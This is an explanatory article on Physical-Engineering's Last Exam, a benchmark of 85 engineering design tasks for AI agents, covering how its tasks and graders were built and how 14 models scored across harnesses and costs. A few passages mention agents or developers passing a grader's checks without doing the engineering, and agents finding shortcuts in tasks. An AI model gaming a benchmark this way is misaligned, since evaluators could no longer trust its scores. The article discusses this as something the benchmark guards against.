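# Physical-Engineering's Last Exam: Google's Benchmark for Engineering Design by AI

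## What Google released in November 2026

Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE) is a benchmark of 85 engineering design assignments for AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems and track progress over time. Each PLE task resembles a job that a client would pay an engineering office to do, such as sizing the cables of a building or correcting a cost estimate before it goes out. The AI system receives a written request and a folder of project documents, 61 files on average, and must hand in finished files, called deliverables, such as a memo, a calculation workbook, an equipment schedule or sometimes a 3D model.

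Thirteen Google researchers, eleven of them at Google Cloud AI Research, made the benchmark with practising engineers whom the company Mercor recruited. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, reports results for 14 language models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 50.6%, with partial credit allowed on each task.

### Models, agents and harnesses

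A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. To open a spreadsheet or save a drawing, it needs additional software, called a harness. The harness gives the model the assignment and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a PDF or run a short program. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. A model working in this loop is called an agent. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, an account of running PLE on the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, Rogge (2026) writes that present-day benchmarks involve tens or hundreds of these tool calls per task. The loop ends when the model stops making requests or reaches the time limit, which is six hours in Google's tests.

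Harnesses differ in the tools they offer and in how they manage the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Programmers use harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for everyday work. The same model can score higher in one harness than in another, so Han and colleagues recommend naming both the model and the harness when reporting a PLE result. A configuration is one model in one harness, and the configuration that scored 50.6% was Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

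Each task runs in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. The container holds the project folder, a place to run code, and applications for documents, spreadsheets, PDFs, mail, calendar and chat. Its only outside connection is to the model, so the agent cannot use the internet to look up a worked solution or request a quote from a supplier. The agent never sees how its work will be scored. When it finishes, the harness shuts down and a grader outside the container examines the files. For some tasks the grader is a program that checks and measures the design. For others, a second language model, the LLM judge, decides whether the deliverable meets each item on a list of yes-or-no criteria.

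### Four kinds of engineer

The word "physical" in the name distinguishes this work from software engineering, where the product is code that a test program can run immediately. Han and colleagues give the example of a new university laboratory, a building that needs all four disciplines in PLE.

Structural engineers design the frame and foundations that hold the laboratory up. In one structural task in PLE, the agent has to choose steel roof decking and joists that will carry the roof's own weight, the snow that drifts against its higher parts, and sideways forces. Civil engineers deal with the ground around the building, including its slopes, access roads and stormwater drains. One civil task is to lay out a campus in phases without encroaching on the wetlands that cross the site. Electrical engineers bring in the power and distribute it. Mechanical engineers in the building trade mostly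 look after heating, cooling and ventilation. One mechanical task is to select cooling towers, pumps and pipes that minimize the total cost of buying and running the system over 25 years. Of the 85 tasks, 30 are mechanical, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural.

All four work under building codes. A building code is a set of technical rules that a government makes binding on construction in its territory. Most of its provisions set minimums or limits, such as the load a floor must bear or the clear space a sprinkler head needs. Cable sizing is one example of how these rules shape a design. Current heats a cable, and too much heat destroys the insulation, so the code gives each size of cable a maximum current, called its ampacity. Ampacity also depends on the cable's surroundings, so copying one number from a table is not enough (the example comes from Leiphone's *91% ≈ 0%？*, a Chinese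 news article about PLE). A long cable also loses voltage along its length, and engineers must keep that loss under a limit.

Thicker cable solves both problems but costs more. An engineer could satisfy every electrical rule by making all the cables far too thick, but the client would pay for unnecessary copper. Much of the skill is staying within the limits without that waste. The PLE task on cable sizing involves low-voltage switchboards, overhead trays and 32 circuits, so a small excess on each circuit adds up.

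A licensed engineer then has to sign the result. In the United States, the states issue the licences and generally require a first examination, four years of professional experience and a second examination lasting eight hours. By signing, the engineer accepts professional responsibility for the design. Han and colleagues say this step is needed because errors in such designs are costly and can be catastrophic. An undersized beam or feeder may also be behind a finished wall by the time anyone notices it.

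PLE's stated aim is to find out whether agents can produce design packages that a licensed reviewer would sign. The programs and the LLM judge score the designs in place of that reviewer. A high score would mean that a design had passed the checks that engineers and Google's researchers thought to write down, but a reviewer with a licence at stake might also look for other things.

### Why the authors wanted another benchmark

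Language models already score above 90% on popular knowledge tests, and Han and colleagues argue that existing engineering benchmarks are little better at showing whether a model can do an engineer's job. Most consist of textbook questions or small design problems whose full specification fits into the prompt. Others test a single tool or skill, such as generating a CAD model (a computer drawing of a part or building) or revising one drawing sheet. An agent can do well on all of these without working out which of three versions of a floor plan is current. On a real project, someone has to do that before any calculation starts, so the PLE folders include outdated revisions and irrelevant sheets alongside the relevant documents.

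Broader benchmarks of office work come closer, with realistic files and finished products. Physical-Engineering's Last Exam acknowledges them but objects to their scoring. If an expert writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, every design that meets them all gets full marks. Two wire schedules can both comply with the code while one costs over 20% more to install. A client would care a great deal about the difference, but both would get the same score on a checklist. For about half of its tasks, PLE therefore adds a measure of cost or performance to the checks.

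"Physical-Engineering's Last Exam" also makes an economic case, citing an estimate by the American Society of Civil Engineers that the United States will fall $3.7 trillion short of the investment its infrastructure needs between 2024 and 2033, and a forecast that puts worldwide infrastructure needs at $94 trillion by 2040. Both sums are mostly for construction, and design is only a part of them. The more than $300 billion that American engineering-services firms take in each year is a better guide to the market that a competent AI designer would enter. None of the three figures measures how much of an engineer's working week consists of tasks like those in PLE.

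The benchmark's name seems to echo Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented that exam as a response to models outgrowing the older tests, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Han and colleagues do not mention the connection. The resemblance is mostly in the title, since no PLE task ends in a short answer that a grader could compare with a key.

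### Mercor's part

Mercor has a large pool of professionals whom it hires out to write and check material for AI developers. It also publishes the *APEX Benchmarks*, which cover professional services, medicine and software engineering, and builds their tasks with its own experts and industry partners. In *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark*, Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) announced 315 tasks in consulting, investment banking and law, put 90 of them online, and made Mercor's evaluation software, Archipelago, free for anyone to use. Google's team packaged PLE's engineering tasks in the same format and built its containers on Archipelago.

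The engineers wrote 44 of the 85 tasks from start to finish (the expert-authored tasks). For the other 41 (the co-authored tasks), they supplied a brief, AI agents built the task from it, and engineers then validated the result and often made it harder. Mercor paid them an average of $4,663 for each expert-authored task and $3,157 for validating and hardening each co-authored task, or roughly $335,000 in all. This high cost per task helps explain why the benchmark has 85 tasks rather than several thousand.

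### The release and its dates

In their October 2026 paper, Han and colleagues described the release as forthcoming. By 5 November, Leiphone was reporting that Google and Mercor had just published PLE, and the English-language trade press covered it on 16 November. The benchmark's dataset page on Hugging Face, google/physical-engineerings-last-exam, has a leaderboard. Rogge linked to it on 28 November, after testing six open models on the benchmark. Hugging Face lists PLE among the benchmarks its site supports directly.

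The public part consists of 29 tasks with their graders, and the plan in the paper also includes the agent harness. Anyone with a suitable computer and access to a model can run these tasks, read the criteria and see where an agent lost points. Because the files of a real building project usually belong to a client, the engineers wrote all the project documents for the expert-authored tasks from scratch. The co-authored tasks use public-domain or permissively licensed material, such as federal design criteria, published standards and vendors' data, along with some files that the team generated. According to Han and colleagues, no task contains confidential client information.

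Google kept the remaining 56 tasks, about two thirds of the benchmark, private to guard against contamination. Once a test is on the web, its questions and answers can end up in the text that developers use to train later models, and a model may then score well because it has already seen the solutions. Publishing the graders also creates a risk that developers will adjust an agent until it passes the particular checks without getting any better at engineering. Keeping tasks private protects against both problems, but it means outsiders can inspect only 29 of the tasks for mistakes and have to rely on Google, Mercor and the engineers for the other 56.

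Google also uses the private set for an open competition. Entrants submit an implementation of an agent, and Google's team evaluates it and posts the result on a public leaderboard. Because entrants submit software rather than answers, the organisers can keep the documents and graders to themselves. People who have no model of their own can compete by changing the harness around an existing one, which Han and colleagues found can shift both the model's score and its cost.

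Because the tasks are split into a public and a private set, a PLE score is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers. Han and colleagues report 50.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on all 85 tasks, while Leiphone reports 48.3% for the same configuration on the 56 private tasks alone. If both figures come from the same runs, the model averaged about 55% on the 29 public tasks, so a developer whose system scores 52% on only the public tasks has not beaten it.

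## What the tasks ask and how they were made

Every PLE task, public or private, has four parts. The instruction is worded like a request from a colleague or client in the middle of a job. The project folder holds the documents the agent has to work from. The deliverable specification lists the files the agent must hand in and their formats. The grader is the set of checks used to score those files.

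Most of the information is in the folder. An instruction may name the documents that govern a design, but the agent has to open them and find the clauses and values that apply. Han and colleagues describe two PLE tasks in detail, one that produces a memo and one that produces a 3D model.

### A cost estimate and a bond

In the memo task, someone named Garrett wants the cost estimate for the third phase of a construction project sent to a surety broker. A surety is a company that charges a fee to guarantee, through a bond, that a developer or contractor will finish promised work. The size of the bond depends on the cost of the work, so an error in the estimate would make the bond the wrong size. The engineer writing the request refuses to release the estimate until someone has compared its Section 2 with the plans.

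The agent has to correct the Section 2 subtotal and list every changed quantity or unit price in a table, with the plan sheet that supports each change. It then calculates a revised bond figure from the new subtotal and rounds it. All of this goes into a memo addressed to Callaway, ready for the engineer to sign. The memo must be dated 31 October 2026 and saved under a specified file name in a specified subfolder.

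The estimate is a spreadsheet, and the drainage design is on three sheets of a nine-sheet PDF plan set. A separate report gives the hydraulic grade line, which is the height water would reach at each point along the drains at the design flow. Such reports usually list pipe sizes and lengths, so they can be checked against the drawings. The agent has to get quantities from the drawings, find the estimate lines that don't match, and reprice those lines under the task's pricing rules.

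The arithmetic is easy once the agent has the right quantities. The task is hard because every discrepancy affects the same total, so the agent must catch them all. One grading criterion, with a weight of 10, requires the memo to state a corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70, while a point about presentation has a weight of 1. An agent that overlooks one wrong pipe length will get a different subtotal and lose the ten points, although it can still earn credit for other criteria. The weighting fits the memo's use, because a broker needs the correct bond figure more than a tidy table.

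### An equipment hall with 128 cabinets

The task that ends in a 3D model is "MEP coordination, hall A". MEP stands for mechanical, electrical and plumbing, the trades whose pipes, ducts and cables share the space above a ceiling. Different people often design these systems on separate drawings. An MEP coordinator fits them together in one model before installation starts, when moving a pipe takes only time.

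The agent starts with a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets on the floor and nothing installed overhead. It has to add cable trays (open metal racks that carry cables), power busways (enclosed metal bars that distribute current), chilled-water pipes for the cooling units, and fire sprinklers. The task folder has only eight files, including floor plans, equipment schedules, schematics and design codes.

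The agent has to combine information from multiple sheets to place an object. The floor plans give positions, the schedules give sizes, and a section, which is a drawing of a vertical cut through the hall, gives heights. The sheets also conflict in places, and the agent has to resolve those conflicts before it draws anything.

The agent then routes the four systems through the ceiling space. The new pipes and trays must not clash with (occupy the same space as) the cabinets, columns or sprinkler heads. Every row of cabinets and every cooling unit needs its connections. The sprinkler and electrical codes also require clear space around certain parts. Within those limits, the agent should keep the routes as short as practical to save material.

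These conditions interact. Leiphone's article on PLE gives the example of a cable tray that cuts through a sprinkler pipe near the ceiling, which can make dozens of pages of correct calculations useless. Moving the tray could fix this, but the new route may be longer, and the agent may then have to recheck the voltage loss in the cables. The order of work also matters, because an agent that lays all its trays first may leave no legal path for the pipes.

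A program grades the finished model by checking for clashes and measuring the routes. A single hard clash or unconnected row of cabinets reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

The hall has many acceptable layouts, some cheaper than others, whereas the estimate has one correct subtotal. Unlike the estimate, the hall is difficult mostly because of its geometry. It has eight files, so it requires much less reading than the typical PLE task.

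### The files that go in and come out

Han and colleagues count 5,170 files in the project folders, but they count a folder's files once for each task that uses it. The 44 expert-authored tasks share 12 folders, and the 41 co-authored tasks have one each, for a total of 53. If the shared folders are roughly average in size, PLE contains about 3,200 distinct files.

The two groups of folders differ more in content than in number of files. Just over half the files in the expert-authored folders are PDFs, a quarter are spreadsheets and data tables, and nearly all the rest are text files, Word documents and e-mails. An agent that reads documents well can make good progress with these. In the co-authored folders, about 13% of the files are computer drawings or building information models (3D models that attach data to each object, such as its type and dimensions), and another 7% are schematics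 and images. The co-authored folders average 38.1 MB per task, compared with 3.0 MB for the expert-authored ones, and the largest has 207 files.

Both groups of folders contain outdated and irrelevant sheets as distractors. Real project folders look like this because engineers reissue a drawing each time the design changes, and the old versions usually stay on the server. Leiphone describes the inconsistencies that result when someone updates a machine's capacity in the equipment schedule but not in the calculation report, or changes the layout but not the list of materials. An agent can read every file correctly and still combine numbers from different versions of the project. The mistake is easy to miss in review because each number appears in a genuine project document.

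The agent has to submit 249 files across the 85 tasks, about 200 of them for the co-authored tasks. An expert-authored task usually requires one file, which is a Word report in 78% of cases and otherwise a workbook or CAD model. A co-authored task requires nearly five files on average. Of these files, 62.5% are schedules, calculation workbooks and data files, another 21% are design narratives and specifications, and 13% are drawings and 3D models. A few tasks also require a script or a plotted sheet.

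When a task requires a package of documents instead of a single memo, the agent has to keep the documents consistent. If it changes a cable size late in the task, it has to update the schedule, the calculations and the drawing. Some of the graders' checks test whether the documents agree, so a package can lose marks for a contradiction between files even if one of them is right.

### Tasks written by engineers

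Civil, electrical and mechanical engineers wrote the expert-authored tasks. They built each one in three stages: the request, the folder and the grading rubric.

The tasks cover a wide range of office work, much of which involves checking what other people have done and writing down a decision. In some, the agent responds to a plan review, which is a set of comments from an authority or client on drawings. In others, it reviews a submittal to check whether a product that a contractor proposes to install meets the specification. It may also have to decide whether a system has enough capacity or whether it is safe to switch on the power, check foundations or the wall thickness of a tank, or write letters that close out a finished project. Most of the tasks in which the agent designs a building system itself, and all ten structural tasks, come from the co-authored half.

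The engineers then wrote the documents the request depends on. They arranged them in folders with names such as Design-Drafting, Cost Estimates, Reports-Studies and Correspondence, which puts the agent in the position of someone who has just joined the job. A folder has 50 to 112 files, including drawings, test reports, motor schedules, meeting minutes and e-mail threads.

On average, nearly four tasks share each folder. Sharing saved the engineers a lot of writing, and it is realistic, because one building project produces many requests. But it also makes the tasks less independent, since a harness that cannot open the drawings in one folder could lose points on several tasks at once. It may also make the private set less secret. Google publishes a task's folder along with the task, and developers could then study the background of any private task that uses the same folder. Han and colleagues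 do not say whether any folder serves both public and private tasks.

In the last stage, the engineer wrote the rubric. Each criterion specifies the file to be read, one yes-or-no condition for the judge to check, a severity and a weight. The 44 tasks have 941 criteria, or about 21 per task. Criteria have to be written with some care, because one like "The memo is accurate" would leave the judge to decide what accuracy means. Stating the exact subtotal leaves the judge almost nothing to decide. Mercor put every task through its own quality control before delivering it to Google.

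The engineers earned an average of $4,663 per task. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for a little over a week of full-time work to write one request, its rubric and a share of a folder.

### Tasks built by AI agents from an engineer's brief

Tasks written by experts are realistic, but producing more of them takes proportionally more of engineers' time. For the co-authored tasks, an engineer contributes much less at first, filling in only a web form with six fields.

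| Field | What the engineer enters |
|---|---|
| Situation | The background of the project and the role that the agent takes on |
| Inputs | The files an engineer would expect to start from, such as building models, schedules, soil data or weather data |
| Goal | A measurable target, such as the lowest installed cost, peak load or route length |
| Constraints | The building codes, physical and safety limits, and hardware compatibility rules that apply |
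| Verification | How a script, a simulator or a rubric could check the result |
| Expected output | The exact file formats of the deliverables |

The goal and verification fields shape the co-authored half of PLE, because an engineer needs a number to improve and a way to check it to fill them in. Sizing cables for the lowest cost fits these fields easily, but persuading a client that the chosen site is a bad one, which is also part of an engineer's job, would be hard to verify.

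The form goes to an agent called the Task Creator, which is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. It drafts the instruction, the project folder and the grader under four written rules. First, the task must rest on real documents that the team has the right to use. Second, its difficulty must come from those documents, not from vague instructions or traps hidden in the grader. Third, the folder may supply ingredients such as dimensions, material properties and limits, but the agent attempting the task must have to calculate or optimise the answer and must not be able to look it up. Fourth, a simulator or an objective rubric must be able to check the deliverables against a reference solution.

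To fill the folder, the Creator works through the job as an engineer would and notes which kinds of document the engineer would consult at each step. It also looks for a published example of the deliverable so that the task can follow the industry's format. Then it collects the documents in their original formats. It checks each source's licence on the publisher's page and leaves out any source whose licence it cannot confirm.

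Han and colleagues also set minimum standards for the finished folder. It must have at least three file formats, some distractors and a plausible arrangement of subfolders, such as separate ones for criteria, specifications, drawings and vendors' data. The information must also be spread over several documents. If one file contained all the limits for a cooling system, an agent could skip the rest of the folder, and the task would resemble the self-contained design problems that PLE's designers criticise.

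The Creator writes a reference solution and a grader, which is a program that checks a list of constraints. These may be limits from engineering codes, physical requirements, limits on operation or purchasing, consistency between documents, or file formats. The Creator aims for about 20 constraints per task, but the 37 of 41 tasks that use this kind of list average 29.9. The other four, which are the two site layouts and two hall-coordination tasks, have their own scoring rules.

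The Creator traces each constraint to its source row in the document and marks it as hard if it concerns safety or feasibility, or soft if it concerns documentation or convention. A design must meet every hard constraint before it earns credit for its cost or performance.

The agent must also list each requirement it applied, with the clause and value, and the grader compares this list with the reference. An agent could otherwise satisfy the limit by choosing an oversized cable, without ever finding the rule. The list lets the grader give credit for finding the right passage in the folder, and it resembles the citations a human reviewer would look for in a calculation.

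Once a draft task is complete, a second agent, the Task Solver, tries to solve it. The Task Solver is also Claude Opus 5, but it runs in Hermes Agent, a harness from Nous Research. It usually makes three separate attempts under the same restrictions as the models later tested on PLE, and it cannot see the grader or the reference solution.

If the Solver's average score is below a set threshold, the task is hard enough to continue. Otherwise, the Creator reads the logs of the attempts to see which files the Solver opened and whether it found a shortcut, then tries to identify which component made the task easy. It may change what the task has to optimise, add constraints to the grader, or return to research for more documents if the folder has too little material. The Solver then tries the new version, and the cycle repeats until the score falls below the threshold.

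The loop also tests the grader. Leiphone points out that a grader that checks only a few easily extracted numbers might pass a file that contains little besides those numbers. If an attempt scores well without the engineering work, the Creator can fix the grader before anyone relies on the score.

Each co-authored task could enter the benchmark only if Claude Opus 5 failed it, so some of the difficulty of this half comes from selection. Han and colleagues describe no such filter for the expert-authored tasks. For the co-authored tasks, they do not report the threshold, how many rounds a typical task needed, or how many drafts never qualified.

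The Solver can also score low because the task is broken. Suppose the Creator misreads a clearance in a drawing and writes the wrong limit into the grader. The Solver reads the drawing correctly but fails the check, so the task looks harder than it is, and a filter that keeps low-scoring tasks would tend to keep it. To catch such errors, an independent audit checks the reference answers, and programs and other agents check the Creator's work at each stage. Separating the checkers from the Creator helps, but agents can share blind spots, particularly when they run on the same model, and a mistake that the Creator and the Solver both make would not show up as a disagreement between them.

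In the last step, one of Mercor's experts reviews the instruction, the files, the grader and the reference solution, and confirms that they are realistic and consistent with each other. Someone with professional experience can notice, for example, that a task requires a pump nobody would buy, or that the grader enforces a clause that does not apply to the building. If the expert sees a way to make the task harder, they add checks and change the instruction, the files and the reference solution to match.

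The average fee for this review was about a third lower than the fee for writing an expert-authored task, not counting the cost of running the agents. That is a modest saving for a method meant to reduce the dependence on engineers' time, but the two methods produced different kinds of tasks. Each co-authored task has its own project folder and several linked deliverables, and most have a program that can measure how good a design is, whereas engineers working alone mainly wrote requests for a single report.

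## Scores of fourteen models in the main experiment

Han and colleagues ran 14 language models on all 85 tasks. Nine are proprietary and available only as a service: four Claude models from Anthropic, three Gemini models from Google, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. The other five are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

Twelve of the models ran in seven harnesses each. Three of these harnesses come from companies that also make the models: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. The other four are Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and Pi. GPT-6 Astra ran only in Codex, and Grok 4.7 ran only in xAI's Grok Build. That makes 86 configurations.

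Each configuration attempted each task three times, and its score is the average over its 255 runs. There were about 22,000 runs across all configurations, each with a six-hour limit and no internet access. The researchers set each model to its highest reasoning setting, which controls how much text a model may produce while it works through a problem. Two of the open-weight models, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Llama 4 Maverick, have no such setting. The researchers repeated any run that failed for reasons outside the agent, such as an error at the model's provider before the first request. If an agent finished without leaving a file that could be graded, the run scored zero.

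Claude Opus 5.5 judged the rubric items for every model, so one of the contestants was also the judge.

The scores include partial credit, so a score of 50% does not mean that an agent completed half of the jobs. In the expert-authored half of the benchmark, a task's score is the weighted share of criteria that the deliverable meets. In the co-authored half, most tasks base 40% of the score on the share of constraints met and 60% on the objective score, which measures how much the design improves on a compliant but unoptimised one. A design that breaks any hard constraint gets none of the 60%. A design that meets every constraint but is no better than the unoptimised one would usually score 40%.

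### From 50.6% down to 0.7%

The table gives each model's best result and its lowest result in any harness. Han and colleagues report dollar costs for only some of the configurations.

| Model | Developer | Best score | Harness for best score | Lowest score | Cost per task at best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50.6% | Claude Code | 47.3% | $17.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 48.3% | Codex (only one tested) | – | $9.15 |
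| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 45.2% | Antigravity | 42.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 43.2% | Claude Code | 31.1% | $8.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 42.6% | Antigravity | 38.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 34.9% | Claude Code | 32.8% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 32.0% | Grok Build (only one tested) | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 28.2% | Claude Code | 17.8% | $2.55 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 25.3% | Codex | 22.3% | – |
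| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 14.2% | Hermes | 13.3% | – |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Alibaba | 6.2% | Hermes | 4.1% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 5.9% | OpenCode | 3.0% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 5.3% | Claude Code and Hermes | 3.7% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.7% | OpenHands and Pi | 0.0% | – |

Only one configuration out of 86 scored above 50%. Five models from three companies scored above 40%, and Claude Fable 5 came next, almost eight points behind the fifth. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.2, got half the top score. The other four open-weight models date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what open models could do by the time Google released the benchmark. Rogge later tested newer open models.

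Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra looks larger in the table than it is. Opus 5.5's score is its best from seven harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra was run in only one. In Codex, the only harness both models used, Opus 5.5 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 48.3%. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.8% across its seven harnesses, half a point above GPT-6 Astra's single result. Opus 5.5 may well be the better engineer, but a one-point lead in a shared harness is weak evidence for that.

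Opus 5.5 has a clearer lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scoring 5.8 to 10.5 points higher across all seven harnesses. Some of this gap may come from how the co-authored tasks were selected, since Claude Opus 5 had to fail each one before it could be included. This favors tasks on which Claude Opus 5 is weak, and a model with different weaknesses would find some of them easier. The effect could reach at most the 41 co-authored tasks. Han and colleagues report separate scores for the two halves of the benchmark only for Opus 5.5, so outsiders cannot work out how large the effect is.

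Performance behind the 50.6% average was also very uneven. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 had a median task score of 43.5%. It scored below 50% on 48 of the 85 tasks, above 90% on seven, and zero in every run on two. Even with the best of the seven harnesses chosen for each task, 35 tasks remain below 50%. This method overstates performance, because choosing the best result afterwards also selects lucky runs.

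### Civil tasks went best and mechanical tasks worst

Han and colleagues break the results down by discipline, and by the way the task was made, for Claude Opus 5.5 only.

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Range over seven harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 18 | 69.9% | 60.7–69.9% |
| Electrical | 27 | 50.7% | 46.7–53.1% |
| Structural | 10 | 46.6% | 40.8–46.6% |
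| Mechanical | 30 | 40.5% | 36.6–41.4% |
| Expert-authored | 44 | 53.1% | 49.2–53.1% |
| Co-authored | 41 | 48.0% | 44.1–49.1% |

Civil tasks had the highest average in every harness and mechanical tasks the lowest, so this order does not depend on the software around the model, though it does depend on which tasks the engineers wrote. A civil task may involve checking a cost estimate against the drawings, while a mechanical one may involve designing a cooling plant with the lowest cost over 25 years. A difference of 29 points between two such groups partly reflects the difference between checking and designing, so it is not enough to conclude that the model knows more about civil engineering than mechanical engineering.

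Structural engineering has the second-lowest average score of the disciplines, at 46.6%. But all ten structural tasks are co-authored, so the two breakdowns overlap. The other 31 co-authored tasks average about 48.5% in the same harness, only about two points higher. With ten structural tasks, a single design going from 0 to 100% would raise their average by ten points.

Co-authored tasks had a lower average score than expert-authored ones in every harness, by between 1.2 and 6.5 points. This difference is modest given how much the two sets differ in origin and scoring rules. It is also hard to interpret, because 48% on a scale that rewards cheap designs and 53% on a checklist measure different things. The amount of work differed much more. In Claude Code, an attempt took 97 minutes on average for a co-authored task and 31 minutes for an expert-authored one.

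### Model against harness

Twelve of the models ran in the same seven harnesses, so the experiment can separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. The best scores of the 14 models span 50 points, while the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses is 3.0 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness.

This is true across all fourteen models, but the comparison somewhat overstates how much the choice of model matters. The range reaches 50 points only because it includes models like Llama 4 Maverick, which nobody choosing an agent for engineering work in late 2026 would consider. The top five models are within eight points of each other, close enough for the harness to change their order. In Claude Code, Gemini 4 Argon beats Claude Opus 5 by 43.2% to 40.8%, but in Antigravity, Opus 5 leads by 42.6% to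 41.7%.

The seven harnesses had similar average scores across the twelve models that used them all, from 23.2% (Hermes and OpenHands) to 24.5% (Claude Code). Models also do not reliably score highest in their own developer's harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored highest in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Google's Antigravity. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 might therefore have scored higher in other harnesses.

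Pi is the only one of the seven harnesses that does not support MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting a model to applications. A model in Pi has to use commands to reach the container's mail, calendar, spreadsheets and other applications. Claude Opus 5.5 had its lowest score in Pi, at 47.3%. But Pi ranks fourth across the twelve models, so a lack of convenient connections to the office software does not seem to be what holds most agents back.

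Two models vary much more than the median of three points. Gemini 4 Argon ranges over 12.1 points, from 31.1% in OpenHands to 43.2% in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.8 Flash over 10.4 points, from 17.8% in Hermes to 28.2% in Claude Code. Most of each range comes from one harness. Without OpenHands, Argon's scores lie within 4.8 points, and without Hermes, Flash's lie within 2.2. This looks more like a poor match between a particular model and a particular harness than a general sensitivity to harnesses, since Argon did well in Hermes and Flash did well in OpenHands. If Argon had been tested only in OpenHands, it would have ranked below Claude Fable 5, which it can outscore by eight points.

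Runs that score zero explain part of the smaller differences. Out of 255 runs per harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had 16 such runs in Pi and 6 in OpenHands. If the ten extra runs had scored about as well as its average run, its result in Pi would have been about two points higher, closing most of the 2.6-point gap between the two harnesses. Zero-score runs don't explain its result in Codex, where Opus 5.5 had 15 of them and still finished third, so its other runs must have scored higher there than in most other harnesses.

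The harness also affects which tasks go well. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code's lead over Pi comes almost entirely from civil and electrical tasks, and both average 40.5% on the 30 mechanical tasks. Codex was the best harness for electrical tasks (53.1%) and the worst for mechanical ones (36.6%). A firm that does one kind of engineering would learn more from the discipline scores than from the overall ranking, though each discipline has so few tasks that some of these differences will be due to chance.

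### Tokens, minutes and dollars

Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code averaged 63 minutes and 27 million tokens per run. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers charge for model use by the token. The model averaged 39.3 million tokens on co-authored tasks and 15.6 million on expert-authored tasks.

These numbers are much larger than the amount of text in a project folder, or than anything an agent could write in an hour, because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step, including the documents the agent has opened so far. It has to do this because the model keeps no memory between requests. A page the agent reads early in the run may be counted a hundred times.

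Providers give a large discount on this repeated text, which they can store temporarily in a cache. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5's prices per million tokens as $4 for new input, $20 for output and $0.20 for input read from the cache. At those prices, 27 million tokens would cost $108 as new input and $5.40 as cached input. The actual average was $17.18 per task, so the great majority of the tokens must have been read from the cache.

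That money would hire an engineer at $100 an hour for about ten minutes, so the model's price is unlikely to deter an engineering firm. Checking a design that may have a serious fault would cost far more. People who run benchmarks would pay about $4,400 for three rounds of 85 tasks with this configuration.

The last few points of score are expensive. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code scores 28.2% at $2.55 per task, and Gemini 4 Argon in the same harness scores 15 points more at $8.21. GPT-6 Astra scores 48.3% for about a dollar more. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scores 2.3 points higher than Astra but costs almost twice as much. Even the best configurations under $0.20 per task score below 7%.

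Harnesses affect the bill more than they affect the score. Han and colleagues give these figures for five of the seven harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5:

| Harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 47.4% | $12.53 |
| Pi | 47.3% | $13.33 |
| OpenHands | 49.9% | $14.82 |
| Claude Code | 50.6% | $17.18 |
| Codex | 49.3% | $35.15 |

Codex cost more than twice as much as Claude Code for a slightly lower score. One possible reason is that Codex received less of the discount for cached text. That discount usually applies only while the beginning of the conversation stays exactly the same. If a harness rewrites the beginning, the provider charges full price for text that the model has already read. Han and colleagues do not say whether this happened in Codex.

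Spending more did not generally improve scores at the top of the price range. The eight most expensive configurations, all Claude models running in Antigravity, Claude Code or Codex, cost between $27 and $54 per task, and all scored lower than Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Claude Fable 5 in Antigravity scored the lowest of the eight, at 33.8%. Franzen calls its successor, Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's flagship models before Opus 5.5, so belonging to a flagship line did not guarantee a good engineering result.

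Newer models can also reach a given score for less money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. Franzen attributes part of this saving to a 20% cut in the price per token and the rest to the model using fewer tokens per task. The PLE results show the gain in quality from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but they include no dollar figure for Opus 5, so they cannot confirm the saving on engineering tasks.

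### The two figures for Claude Opus 5.5

Leiphone reports that Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% on the private tasks, which happens to equal GPT-6 Astra's score on the full benchmark. Because the scores cover different sets of tasks, they don't show that the models tied.

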